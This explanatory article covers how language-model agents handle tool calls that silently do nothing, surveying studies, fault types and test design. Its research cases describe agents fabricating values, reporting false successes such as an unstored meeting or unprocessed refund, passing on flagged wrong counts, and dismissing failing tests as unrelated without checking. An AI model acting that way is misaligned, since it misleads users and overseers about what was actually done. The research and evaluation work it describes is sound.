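# How language-model agents respond when tool calls silently do nothing

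## How a tool call can do nothing without reporting an error

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by using tools, for example to search a database, edit a file, book a flight or run a command. The agent reads each result and then chooses the next step. A broken tool often returns an explicit error, such as a timeout or the message "permission denied", which the agent can read and act on. In what researchers call a silent failure, the tool accepts the request and returns something that looks normal, but it has changed nothing or found nothing of use.

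Silent failures matter because people are left waiting for a refund or backup that hasn't happened. They can also help distinguish between two reasons an agent might keep using a tool that does nothing. It may have misread the situation, or it may be repeating a routine with little regard for its goal.

### The agent loop

A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a function or command, or to call a web service. The harness, which is the program around the model, carries out the request and returns the result to the model.

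Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes the cycle. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema (a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes). When the user makes a request, the model writes either an answer or a tool call, such as a call to a weather tool with "San Francisco, CA" as the location. If it writes a call, the harness runs the matching code and adds the output to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes again. The model then writes with both its call and the output in context, and the cycle repeats until it writes a message to the user instead of another call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent and gives "I added the architecture.md you asked for" as a typical closing message. That message ends the turn, and nothing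 in the basic loop checks that the file exists.

During a task, the model gets all its new information about the world from returned content, which is nearly always text. It receives a tool's schema and results, but never its code. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a result as an identifier that ties it to the call, optional content such as "15 degrees", and an optional flag that marks an error. A result with no content is therefore valid, and nothing in it tells the model whether the tool worked. Some errors also never reach the model. The *Errors* page of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, distinguishes tool errors, which the model receives, from protocol errors, which it does not.

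*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes a tool call's effect from the response the agent receives. An agent takes an action *a*, the world moves from state *S* to state *S′*, and the agent receives a response *r* through a separate channel. Agent designs commonly treat *r* as an accurate account of the change from *S* to *S′*, but with real services it may not be. For example, a payment can go through on the server while the agent receives a timeout error. In a silent failure, the action has no effect, but the response doesn't report an error.

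Renaming one field can be enough to make a tool ignore part of a call without reporting an error. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar service for an experiment on outdated experience and had agents schedule meetings with it. After one agent had scheduled an event by listing the participants in a field named "attendees", the field was renamed "guests". When asked to schedule a meeting called "Security Review" with Grace and Erin, the agent used "attendees" again, although the tool definition in its context now listed "guests". The service ignored the field it did not recognise, returned "accepted: true", and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event successfully.

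Every step there looked normal to the agent because the call was well formed and the response was positive. The agent did have one clue, the new field name in the tool definition, and it could have found a much better one by retrieving the stored event from the calendar.

### Four kinds of silent failure

The calendar case is a no-effect write, in which the service accepts a call meant to change something but the intended change does not happen. Command-line programs can fail this way too. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran programs that ask a question before acting, with input closed so that no answer could come. Of 156 such invocations, 18 returned status 0, the conventional code for success, without doing what the command requested. The deletion command "rm -i", which asks for confirmation, left the files in place. The harness contributed to this failure, since seven of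 the eight harnesses they examined close a command's input when no terminal is attached.

The natural way to detect a write that had no effect is a read-back, a call that reads the stored state after the write. For the meeting, this takes one more call to a tool the agent already has, but the extra calls add up. When Xu and colleagues told agents to read back and correct every write, the agents used between 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, including corrections, compared with about three for agents whose knowledge of the interface was current. A read-back can also be wrong, because many services copy data between machines with a delay. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a read straight after a write may reach a copy that has not yet received the update. The agent may then think a successful write failed and repeat it, which may create a second invoice or send a second email. Their checking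 procedure therefore allows three verdicts on a write: done, not done, and unknown.

An empty read is a query that returns no results, which is often the correct answer. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial people-search service for staff at companies of a certain size. The query returned 28,417 people with the seniority term "vp" but zero with "vice_president", which is not in the vendor's vocabulary. Both responses carried HTTP 200, the web's code for success. An agent that sees only the zero cannot tell whether the search matched nobody or used an invalid term. Repeating the query doesn't help, because it returns zero again. The agent can instead compare the result with that of the same query using a value known to be valid, or with the suspect filter removed. This takes one or two more calls and some knowledge of which values are valid, which the agent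 may not have.

A stale read returns real data that is out of date, and an unchanged read returns the same data as before. Examples are an account balance from last week and a status page that still shows "pending" after the job has finished. A date or version number in the response may reveal the problem without another call. Otherwise the agent has to wait and read again, which takes time, or find the same fact another way. Repeating a call makes the most sense in this case, because agents often check on unfinished work. In the session logs of six developers, Yang and colleagues counted 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still running. A rule that treats every repeated call as a symptom would therefore flag a lot of sensible polling.

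The hardest silent failure to catch is a plausible but wrong value. Li and colleagues gave the same people-search service a company size of "51-200", although the service's format uses a comma instead of a hyphen. It returned 160,884 people, the same number as a search with no company size. The service had ignored the filter and run a broader search. A large result count is less likely to raise suspicion than a zero.

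No inspection of that one response would reveal the fault, but several responses together can. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, use an identity from elementary counting. Suppose an agent wants the number of tissue samples that are from the liver and from women. On a service that works, and where every sample has a recorded sex,

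N(liver and female) + N(liver and not female) = N(liver).

If the service ignores the filter on sex, all three queries return the liver total, and the left side of the identity is twice the right. The check requires two extra queries for each filtered count. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that it misses consistent errors. For example, a service that always matches on the start of a word when the user wanted the whole word still satisfies the identity.

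Of these four kinds, only the no-effect write concerns an action. Empty reads, stale reads and plausible wrong values concern the data a tool returns. An agent that handles one sort of failure well may not handle the other well. For example, a model may use general knowledge to recognise an absurd temperature, but not to work out whether Grace is on the guest list.

### What an agent can do next

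Suppose an agent asks a bank's internal tool for an account balance, and the tool returns the status "ok" with the value "#Zx!!". *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to define its labels, and the case also illustrates the whole range of responses well.

The agent may notice the problem, meaning that its next output treats the result as a problem. It may repeat the call. Repeating it with the same arguments can work only if the fault is transient. It may check the result with a read-back or one of the comparisons above. It may also switch to another tool that could supply the balance.

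The agent may also stop and answer. Fabrication means stating a specific value or result that no tool output supports, such as a balance of $4,182.30. Sethi and colleagues also count relaying garbage output ("The current balance is #Zx!!"), so their rates cover more than invented results. In an honest failure, the agent ends without the result and says so. Two other responses fall between fabrication and honest failure. The agent may give the value with a warning, or refuse to give it for a made-up reason, such as claiming it has no access to account balances when the tool exists to provide them.

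A false success is a report that a task is done when the state of the environment shows that it is not. It is the equivalent, for actions, of a fabricated value. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. A report can be a false success even if the agent had some reason to believe it. The calendar agent's closing message was a false success, but calling it a fabrication would be harsh because the word "accepted" gave it some support.

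Agents that notice a problem do not always act on it or report it accordingly. Dip and colleagues gave agents wrong counts and had a second model, equipped with the results of a consistency check, flag them as suspect. The agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. With a plain warning from an earlier version of the check, they did so in 64.4%. The agents had registered the warning in some sense, since their stated confidence was 1.00 when nothing was wrong but 0.43 after a warning, and two in five of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. These experiments tested corrupted data, not lost actions.

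Agents can also change their actions without noticing a fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models, which write out their deliberation before they respond, with ordinary models from the same families, across explicit errors and corrupted values. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered the task about equally often. A changed action is therefore poor evidence that an agent has noticed a fault, and a final score alone cannot distinguish an agent that missed the problem from one that noticed it but found no way around it.

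### The broken calculator

Research on the subject took its vocabulary from *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), which named "silent" tool errors and distinguished them from the malformed inputs that usually trigger an error message. The paper divided the agent's problem into detecting a failure, identifying which component caused it, and planning a recovery. It tested detection.

Their main experiment used arithmetic. They generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and gave each to five models together with the output of a calculator. In the broken condition they had altered that output by replacing a digit, shifting the magnitude or flipping the sign, so that 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. The accuracy figures, in percent, were these:

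| Model | Best result without a tool | Working calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 |

GPT-3.5 could solve most of the problems alone but got fewer than a quarter right when given a faulty calculator. (The largest loss is 47% according to the paper's text, but 62.6 points based on the figures in its appendix.) The models tended to copy the wrong output and justify it. A short disclaimer that the tool can sometimes give incorrect answers greatly improved accuracy in some cases, raising GPT-3.5's from 46% to 81% when it also reasoned step by step.

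In an easier task, the model only had to decide whether to accept or reject an output. Half the outputs were correct, so guessing would score 50%, and GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly with no disclaimer. So although it had mostly accepted the broken calculator's answers, it could often tell that something was wrong when asked to judge them. Rejections correlated more closely with how different the wrong answer looked as a string of characters than with how far off it was as a number.

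A further test used ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated robot, where the errors arose naturally. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the robot's camera image and accepted or rejected the output of either its object detector or its action planner. The best F1 scores, which account for both missed errors and false alarms and have a maximum of 100, were 69 for the detector and 65 for the planner. The planner test is the closest to an action that does nothing, but the models had to predict whether a proposed action would fail, not detect afterwards that one had failed.

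These models are old now, and they could not retry the call or consult another tool. The calculator's output was in the prompt from the start, so a model could only trust it or override it. Later work put the fault in the middle of a multi-step task, where an agent can do all of these things. The usual method is fault injection, in which the experimenter makes a tool fail at a chosen point and compares what the agent does next with a clean run, the same task with every tool working. Kraishan ran 1,920 such trials in settings that included file systems, travel booking and trading. However, the silent fault in these trials changed only the value the tool returned. The underlying state was the same as after a successful call, so an agent that booked a flight still had its booking.

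## Designing the test: which silent failure to inject and what to compare it with

A fault-injection test is informative about deployed agents only if real tools fail in the way the experimenter has chosen. Several groups have found many silent failures in working APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a service) and in ordinary command-line programs, but most involve the data a tool returns rather than lost actions.

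### Which silent failures real tools produce

Li and colleagues tested many services from 27 vendors, including the people-search service that did not recognise "vice_president". For each parameter, they tried variants that a language model might write, such as a synonym or a different number format, and compared the results with those for a valid value and for no value.

The best predictor of silent failure was how the vendor had published the rule for valid values. Some rules are in the schema in machine-checkable form, such as a list of permitted values, while others appear only in the text of the description. Excluding variants that the service understood, 44 of the 61 that broke a description-only rule failed silently, compared with none of the 111 that broke a machine-checkable rule. In 110 of those 111 cases, the error came from Monid, an intermediary that checks each call against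 the schema before passing it on, so the result depends on having such a checker in place. (Li and colleagues disclose an affiliation with Monid's operator.) Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions had any machine-checkable constraint.

The rate for sentence-only rules may be too low. Li and colleagues excluded 42 parameters because even a valid value didn't change the result, which made a dropped filter impossible to detect. The service may always ignore some of those parameters.

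Dip and colleagues deliberately made plausible mistakes in calls to 15 public research APIs. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148, 691 times the correct count of 4,225, while iNaturalist's count was less than double the correct one. Six of the 14 APIs they could test for missing records returned fewer than the call requested, with no error, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Eleven of the 15 APIs failed silently in at least one of these ways when a call contained a mistake, but the share of ordinary calls that fail silently will be much lower.

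Data can also go missing when the agent makes no mistake. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 biology resources in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. A language model read the documentation and bug reports and proposed likely failures, an agent ran queries designed to expose them, and two of the researchers checked 198 test cases by hand. They confirmed 91 silent failures, of which 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that adapts an API for an agent's use. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. For example, the API of ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, marks which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops that field. Singh and colleagues point out that 91 out of 198 isn't an estimate of how often tools fail, since the audit looked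 for suspected faults.

All three surveys concern reads. The best measurement of lost actions is LITMUS, the catalogue of command-line programs in which "rm -i" left files in place. Yang and colleagues ran each command three times with its input closed and then checked whether the requested action had happened. The 156 outcomes were these:

| Outcome with input closed | Commands |
|---|---|
| Failed with an error code | 81 |
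| Completed normally | 31 |
| Returned the success code without acting | 18 |
| Hung | 14 |
| Acted without the usual confirmation | 12 |

Most of the 18 silent skips came from commands that ask for a confirmation (10 of 47) or offer a menu (5 of 13). None of the 32 commands that ask for a password or other credential skipped its action. The 12 commands that went ahead without an answer pose a different danger. For example, "ssh-keygen" wrote a key with an empty passphrase. When Yang and colleagues instead attached a terminal and typed nothing, 123 of 125 commands hung. Whether a given command produces a no-effect write or a long wait therefore depends on the harness.

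LITMUS contains only commands that prompt for input, so its rate of 11.5% doesn't apply to commands in general. Yang and colleagues also replayed commands that had stalled in public runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 70 stalled again. Closing the input ended all 70. Of these, 41 returned the success code, but 12 of those 41 hadn't done the work.

A harness can also alter a command on its way to the program. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 shell calls from real work sessions on Windows. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Where it changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. These calls did the wrong thing rather than nothing, but they show that the harness may add faults of its own to the one the experimenter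 injects. Judges who saw only the transcripts blamed the model for 95.1% of the failures in these sessions, although the path from harness to program had caused more than half.

None of these studies measured how often web services accept a write and lose it, as when a booking system confirms a change and then discards it. Such a fault is plausible, and there are individual cases of lost writes. *Resilient Write* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried in April 2026 to save a document containing redacted login headers. Something blocked the write without any signal, and the agent tried again with identical content. An experimenter who wants a well-documented fault can instead use an ignored filter or a missing field for reads, and a skipped command for writes.

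### Choosing the fault

Reads are easier to corrupt than writes. The experimenter alters a returned value, leaves the stored data alone and grades the agent's answer against the true value. The same response may also contain evidence that the value is false. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into simulated retail and airline services. One fault moves a trip's return date earlier but leaves the outbound flight unchanged, so an agent can detect the problem by comparing the two dates. Another suppresses a change to a reservation but still returns "status: success". Nothing in that response contradicts the message, so the agent has to read the reservation again to discover the failure. An agent that misses this second fault may not have checked the reservation, while one that misses the first has overlooked evidence it already received.

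A write that silently fails is the better test of whether an agent tracks its goal, because the goal is a change in the world and the experimenter can check directly whether that change happened.

A test of write calls needs to record more than the response, because a write can fail before or after the change becomes permanent (the commit). The benchmark in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) logs separately whether the service accepted the request, began work, committed the change, and generated and delivered a response. In such a log, a no-effect write appears as an accepted request and a normal response with no committed change. In the reverse case, the change is committed but the response never arrives. Repeating the call does no harm in the first case but may create a duplicate in the second. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) includes faults before and after the commit, and its executor records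 whether the operation ran, which the agent's transcript may not show.

Retrying a call can get past a transient fault but not a persistent one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared with probability 0.5 on a retry. If retries are independent, at least one of three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so it makes sense for an agent to keep trying. The paper's other six fault types, including truncated results, never cleared. Kraishan's faults occurred once and later calls worked normally, so an agent could recover by repeating the call even when the fault was a corrupted value. Dip and colleagues made their faults recur on every call, and sending each call twice left 74.4% of answers wrong, compared with 74.0% without the extra call.

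Testing how agents respond to a tool that has stopped working requires a persistent fault. The agent can't know on its first retry that the fault is persistent, so one or two repeats are weak evidence that it is retrying blindly. The experimenter also has to decide which calls the fault affects. He et al. identify the affected request by its reservation, flights, cabin and payment method. If a fault blocks only requests that match on such details, an agent could get past it by changing an argument that has nothing to do with the problem. Disabling the tool for the rest of the run prevents this but also disrupts any later step that needs the same tool.

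The timing of the fault affects both what the agent has seen and what it can still do. An early fault leaves plenty of steps for recovery, and later steps may reveal the problem. A late fault comes after the tool has worked several times, which makes it better for studying habit, but the agent may then run out of steps. Kraishan aimed to inject faults in the middle of each task, but they mostly fired near the beginning. The median fault fired at step 3, while the reference solutions had a median of seven calls, and 42.1% of faults fired at step 1 or 2. Runs stopped after 15 tool calls, and 27% reached that limit. An experimenter who varies the timing should therefore give the agent the same number of steps after the fault, whenever it occurs.

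A task can be designed with or without another way to reach the goal. Kaynar and colleagues built an alternative route into each of their 30 tasks, which makes it possible to distinguish agents that adapt from agents that give up. Without an alternative, the only good outcome is for the agent to report honestly that it failed, so the task is a purer test of honesty. *AgentFaultBench* includes a control of this sort, in which the service refuses every write with an explicit error. The sandbox's permissions can also greatly affect recovery. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction on tasks with a "permission denied" error, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Those errors were explicit, but the same issue arises with a no-effect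 write if the agent can, for example, edit the calendar's database directly.

The last choice is between simulated and real tools. Li and colleagues object to simulators that generate responses from a tool's documentation, since no documentation mentions that the service will silently discard a parameter. Live services have the real faults but are hard to control. One query in their study returned 3,216,043 records and then, two calls later, 3,216,042. One vendor used the same code for an overloaded service and an invalid request. Experiments on live services could also lose real bookings.

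A reasonable compromise is to run real software locally. Kaynar and colleagues used real files, real databases and a local web server, with a layer in between that injected most of the faults. The choice of faults can still make the test less realistic. Dip and colleagues injected several types on their local services, but their survey of public APIs gives evidence for only some of them, mainly the ignored filter.

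### What to compare the run with

A run without the failure shows whether the agent can otherwise do the task. The TRIPWIRE benchmark, also from Yang and colleagues, is a good model for a close comparison. It has 25 pairs of command-line tasks. Both versions of a task have the same instructions and are checked by the same script, which is hidden from the agent and examines the final state. They differ in one detail, such as a command option or a configuration file, so that only one version prompts for an answer before acting. The experimenters don't need to inject a failure, because any failure comes from how the program itself handles the unanswered prompt.

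Even well-matched pairs can differ in how they fail. With input closed, the programs in the first 15 pairs skipped the action in seven cases, took a forbidden action in four, reported failure in three and hung in one. Anyone studying no-effect writes should look at the seven skipped actions separately.

Comparing a silent failure with a clean run can't show whether the silence matters, because an agent may do badly simply because the tool is broken. The test also needs a run with an explicit error at the same point in the same task. Kaynar and colleagues ran such a comparison for reads, keeping the tool, the moment and the persistence of the fault fixed and varying only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned a misleading partial result and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. Comparing whatever faults happen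 to be in a test suite is less reliable. In Kraishan's experiment, missing tools and renamed parameters struck at a median of step 5 and corrupted values at step 2, so a difference between them could partly reflect timing. Timeouts also struck at step 2, so they are a fairer comparison for corrupted values.

The experimenter also has to repeat the clean runs, because agents vary from run to run. Kraishan found that two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Agreement was 84.4% for one Claude model but 41.7% for three of the six models. Runs with a corrupted value matched a clean run 60.4% of the time. Without a second clean run, the fault would seem to have changed the end state in two runs in five, but agreement was only about three points lower than between clean runs, which is within ordinary variation. Only removing a tool altogether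 clearly lowered agreement, to 39.9%.

Kraishan treated two runs as agreeing only if every public field of the environment matched. A test of one write can compare just the records that the task should change. The clean runs provide a final state for comparison and also show how often an agent reports problems that aren't there.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, does not remove the variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of software repairs. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. A fault that seems to lower an agent's score by two points in a single pass over the tasks may therefore have had no effect.

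### Checking that the fault did what it should

An injected fault does nothing if the agent never makes the call it targets. In Kraishan's study, timeout faults fired in 99% of trials and corrupted-value faults in 97%, but missing-tool faults fired in only 71% and renamed-parameter faults in 74%. Kraishan dropped the 226 trials in which the fault hadn't fired, which left a selected group of runs in which the agent chose to use the affected tool. Kaynar and colleagues kept all 2,100 of their faulted runs, including 118 in which the fault never fired, which avoids the selection but dilutes the effect. A study can report the result both ways without any extra runs.

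The log should record whether the injected fault fired. In Dip and colleagues' setup, the server reports which fault is active, and the test does not start if it is the wrong one. This confirms that the fault is switched on, but not that the agent encountered it. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), which studies agents' actions across crashes and lost responses, records the presence of a fault separately from the outcome and doesn't treat a missing receipt as proof that the fault occurred. Similarly, a missing calendar event doesn't prove that the fault fired, because the agent may never have tried to create the event.

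A fault can also fire and change nothing. Kaynar and colleagues' "partial success" fault, which truncates or otherwise degrades a result, fired in 307 of the 324 runs assigned to it, but in 84 of those 307 there was nothing to degrade, for example because the query had returned a single row. Counting such runs can considerably distort the headline rate. Agents fabricated an answer in 124 of the 324 runs (38.3%), but the fault altered a result in only 223. If all the fabrications came from those 223, the rate among them would be 56%. The same problem arises with writes when a call asks for what is already true, such as setting a meeting to 10:00 when it is already at 10:00. Suppressing that call leaves the data just as a working tool would have. Comparing snapshots of the data before and after the call with the result of the same call on a working copy will catch this.

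The experimenter should confirm that the task is still solvable, preferably by running a script that solves it with the fault switched on. If the script fails, the task belongs with those that test whether the agent honestly reports failure. Scoring should be based on the stored state, and it helps to score other requirements separately, because an agent can repair the damage and still format its answer incorrectly. *AgentFaultBench* distinguishes having the correct files and records from full success, which also requires the prescribed checks and a correctly formatted answer.

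Finally, the agent must be able to see the lost effect if it looks. He and colleagues make this precise with three moments in a run: T_F, when the agent receives the false response; T_E, when valid evidence against it has appeared in the agent's context; and T_S, when the agent first uses the disputed fact after the fault, for example by telling the customer that the flight has changed. They admit a fault to the benchmark only if some permitted sequence of calls gives

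T_E < T_S.

They also count evidence as valid only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false response, concerns the same record and the same request, rests on information the fault has not altered, and is enough to contradict the response given what the agent knows. If an update was suppressed, reading the reservation back meets these conditions unless a later write has changed the reservation or the fault also falsifies the read.

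An agent that could have found the evidence may not have found it. Among 1,191 faulted runs, He and colleagues identified 44 in which the agent relied on the false information and the evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs, and only afterwards in the other 27. Only the 17 can support the claim that agents disregard evidence in front of them. The other 27 support the claim that agents act before checking, which may need a different remedy.

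### A worked design: one calendar write

Suppose an agent has to schedule three meetings and then message the participants. It has one tool that creates events, one that lists them, one that imports an event from a file and one that sends messages. The first two events go through normally. From the third onwards, the experimenter puts the event-creating tool into one of three conditions:

| Condition | Event stored | Response to the agent |
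|---|---|---|
| Working | Yes | "accepted: true" and an event number |
| Explicit error | No | "error: calendar unavailable" |
| No effect | No | "accepted: true" and an event number |

The no-effect condition leaves the calendar in the same state as the explicit error, but gives the agent the same kind of response as the working tool. If agents do worse in the no-effect condition than with an explicit error, the missing event can't be the reason, since both conditions lack it. The fault affects every later call to the tool, whatever its arguments. The listing tool always shows the true calendar and the import tool always works, so the agent can discover the problem and work around it.

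Before the experiment, a script confirms that the import route works and that the third event is absent from the list after a no-effect call. During it, the harness logs every call, whether an event was stored and whether the agent listed the calendar before sending its messages. Afterwards, a checker that the agent never sees looks for the third meeting. With 50 different tasks and one run of each per condition, invented but plausible results might be:

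| Condition | Meeting in calendar | Honest failure | False success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 47 | 0 | 3 |
| Explicit error | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| No effect | 14 | 6 | 30 |

The 36 recoveries after an explicit error would show that the agent can usually find the import tool. Its 14 recoveries in the no-effect condition would then be better explained by the agent not noticing the problem than by it lacking an alternative. If the log showed that the agent had listed the calendar in only four of the 30 false successes, the other 26 would be failures to check. Those four would be harder to explain, because the agent had listed the calendar and still reported success.

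How much trust does the figure of 30 out of 50 deserve? For independent runs, the standard error of a proportion p over n runs is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.069,

or about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. That is ample for a comparison with the 4% of false successes after an explicit error. It isn't enough to rank two models. If a second model had a rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, as large as the difference itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter would need about 385 runs per model.

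The calculation assumes 50 different tasks. It is tempting to write ten and run each five times, but runs of one task tend to end alike, so the later ones add less information. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variance between tasks, σ_b², from the variance between runs of the same task, σ_w². With n tasks and T runs of each, the standard error of the average is

√((σ_b² + σ_w²/T)/n).

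Running each task more times reduces only the error from variation within tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 every time. Variation within tasks made up only 34% of the total variance. If the calendar tasks behaved similarly, running ten tasks five times each would give a standard error of about 13 points, nearly twice that of running 50 different tasks once each.

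Using the same ten tasks in every condition makes the conditions easier to compare. Differences in task difficulty largely cancel, and the random error in the gap between two conditions falls to about 6 points, assuming the same 34% in both. But the gap is then measured only for those ten tasks. A fault might do far more damage in a task where the agent never opens the calendar again than in one where the next step lists the day's meetings, and running either task five more times would not reveal that.

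## Measuring whether the agent notices

The calendar test records whether the third meeting exists and whether the agent opened the calendar, but not whether the agent suspected anything. An experimenter has to infer that from what the agent says or does after the faulty result, and either can mislead.

### What the agent says and what it does

Some researchers judge whether an agent noticed by labeling whether its next message treats the result as a problem. An agent that notices but says nothing counts as a miss, and agents can easily go from one tool call to the next without comment. Reading more of the agent's text only partly solves this. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered one input to a task, such as the user's request or a tool's description, and examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash's complete reasoning and actions in 30 failed runs. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be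 wrong. But the sample included only failed runs, so it left out any in which the model noticed the problem and worked around it.

An agent that mentions a problem may still not take it seriously. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to software in stages, 367 stages ended with the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. In most of those cases, the agent hadn't checked whether the test also failed before its changes.

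The alternative is to look at behaviour, such as a read-back, a fresh query or a changed call. This can catch an agent that notices a problem but doesn't mention it, though an agent may also check out of habit or change course for unrelated reasons. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, scored words and behaviour separately. They altered the results of data-analysis tools and left the source tables intact, so their experiment concerns corrupted data rather than calls that do nothing. They counted a check only if the agent made a new, relevant call after receiving an altered result. In 101 of the 1,572 runs where later results could also be altered, the agent checked and still gave the planted wrong answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check returned altered data, so the agents may have had no good evidence to go on. All these runs also included a second pass through the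 task, which produces checks whether or not the agent suspects anything.

An agent's behaviour can also mislead if it never runs the faulty tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one argument of an agent's first tool call to a wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of 175 runs and often invented its answers, yet in an earlier analysis of these experiments it appeared to reject 95% of the injected errors.

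### What agents noticed in Kraishan's experiment

Kraishan measured noticing, changing course and recovery separately in the same runs. The 24 multi-step tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated services keep track of their own state. The six models were three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Every model attempted every task twice in each of five conditions, for 1,440 trials. Kraishan ran another 480 trials, bringing the total to 1,920, in which the Claude pair had an extra instruction to check each result. The instruction didn't improve detection.

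One condition had no fault, and the other four had one each. Three of the faults returned an explicit error: a timeout, a notice that the tool was unavailable, or a rejection of the call as if the service had renamed a parameter. The fourth let the call succeed but corrupted the value it returned, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.

A judge model then read the tool call, the result and what the agent said next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan didn't tell the judge which condition a trial belonged to, and also had it label clean runs at their midpoint.

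| Result the agent received | Trials | Treated as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
| Corrupted value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

The three explicit errors call for different responses (trying again, finding another tool, rewriting the call), yet their detection rates were within half a point of one another. Detection rates for timeouts and corrupted values differed by almost 33 points, although both occurred at the same median step. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of a result. An agent can read an error message without knowing anything about the task, but it can spot a corrupted value only by comparing it with something else, for example a fuel level with the size of the tank. Sethi and colleagues similarly found that agents report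 a failure honestly when told of it, and attribute most fabrication to agents having to infer the failure.

The bottom row of the table is easy to overlook, but the middle row means little without it. An agent that objected to every result would detect 100% of corrupted values. These agents objected to more than a quarter of correct ones, so some of the 58.8% must be complaints that happened to coincide with a fault. For a rough correction, suppose that agents really notice a fraction *d* of corrupted values and object to the rest as often as they object to correct results. Then

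0.588 = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.268,

which gives *d* ≈ 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors. On this estimate, agents noticed fewer than half of the corrupted values, though the baseline is not perfectly matched. The corrupted values arrived at a median of step 2, which may be earlier than the midpoint of a typical clean run, and agents may complain more or less often later in a task.

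The baseline leaves out clean runs in which the simulated service returned a real error, such as a failed login. Agents acknowledged 90% of those errors, about the same rate as for injected errors, which suggests the injected errors were realistic enough.

### How far to trust the labels

Kraishan checked the judge against 100 trials labelled by hand. The original scheme had three labels: no reaction, acknowledgement, and noticing something odd but explaining it away. The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa,

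κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With three labels κ was .47, which is poor. Of the 32 disagreements, 19 were cases that Kraishan read as acknowledgement and the judge as explaining away. Merging those two labels raised agreement to 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had labelled, and κ to .69. Chance alone would give about 55% agreement here.

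The judge and the author still disagreed on about one trial in seven. Random mistakes shrink the differences between conditions, so they can't explain the 32-point gap. Bias might explain part of it, because the judge could see the error message and may have been more likely to count a vague reply as an acknowledgement. Merging the labels also loses a distinction, because an agent that remarks on a strange value and then explains it away now counts as having noticed, just like one that investigates.

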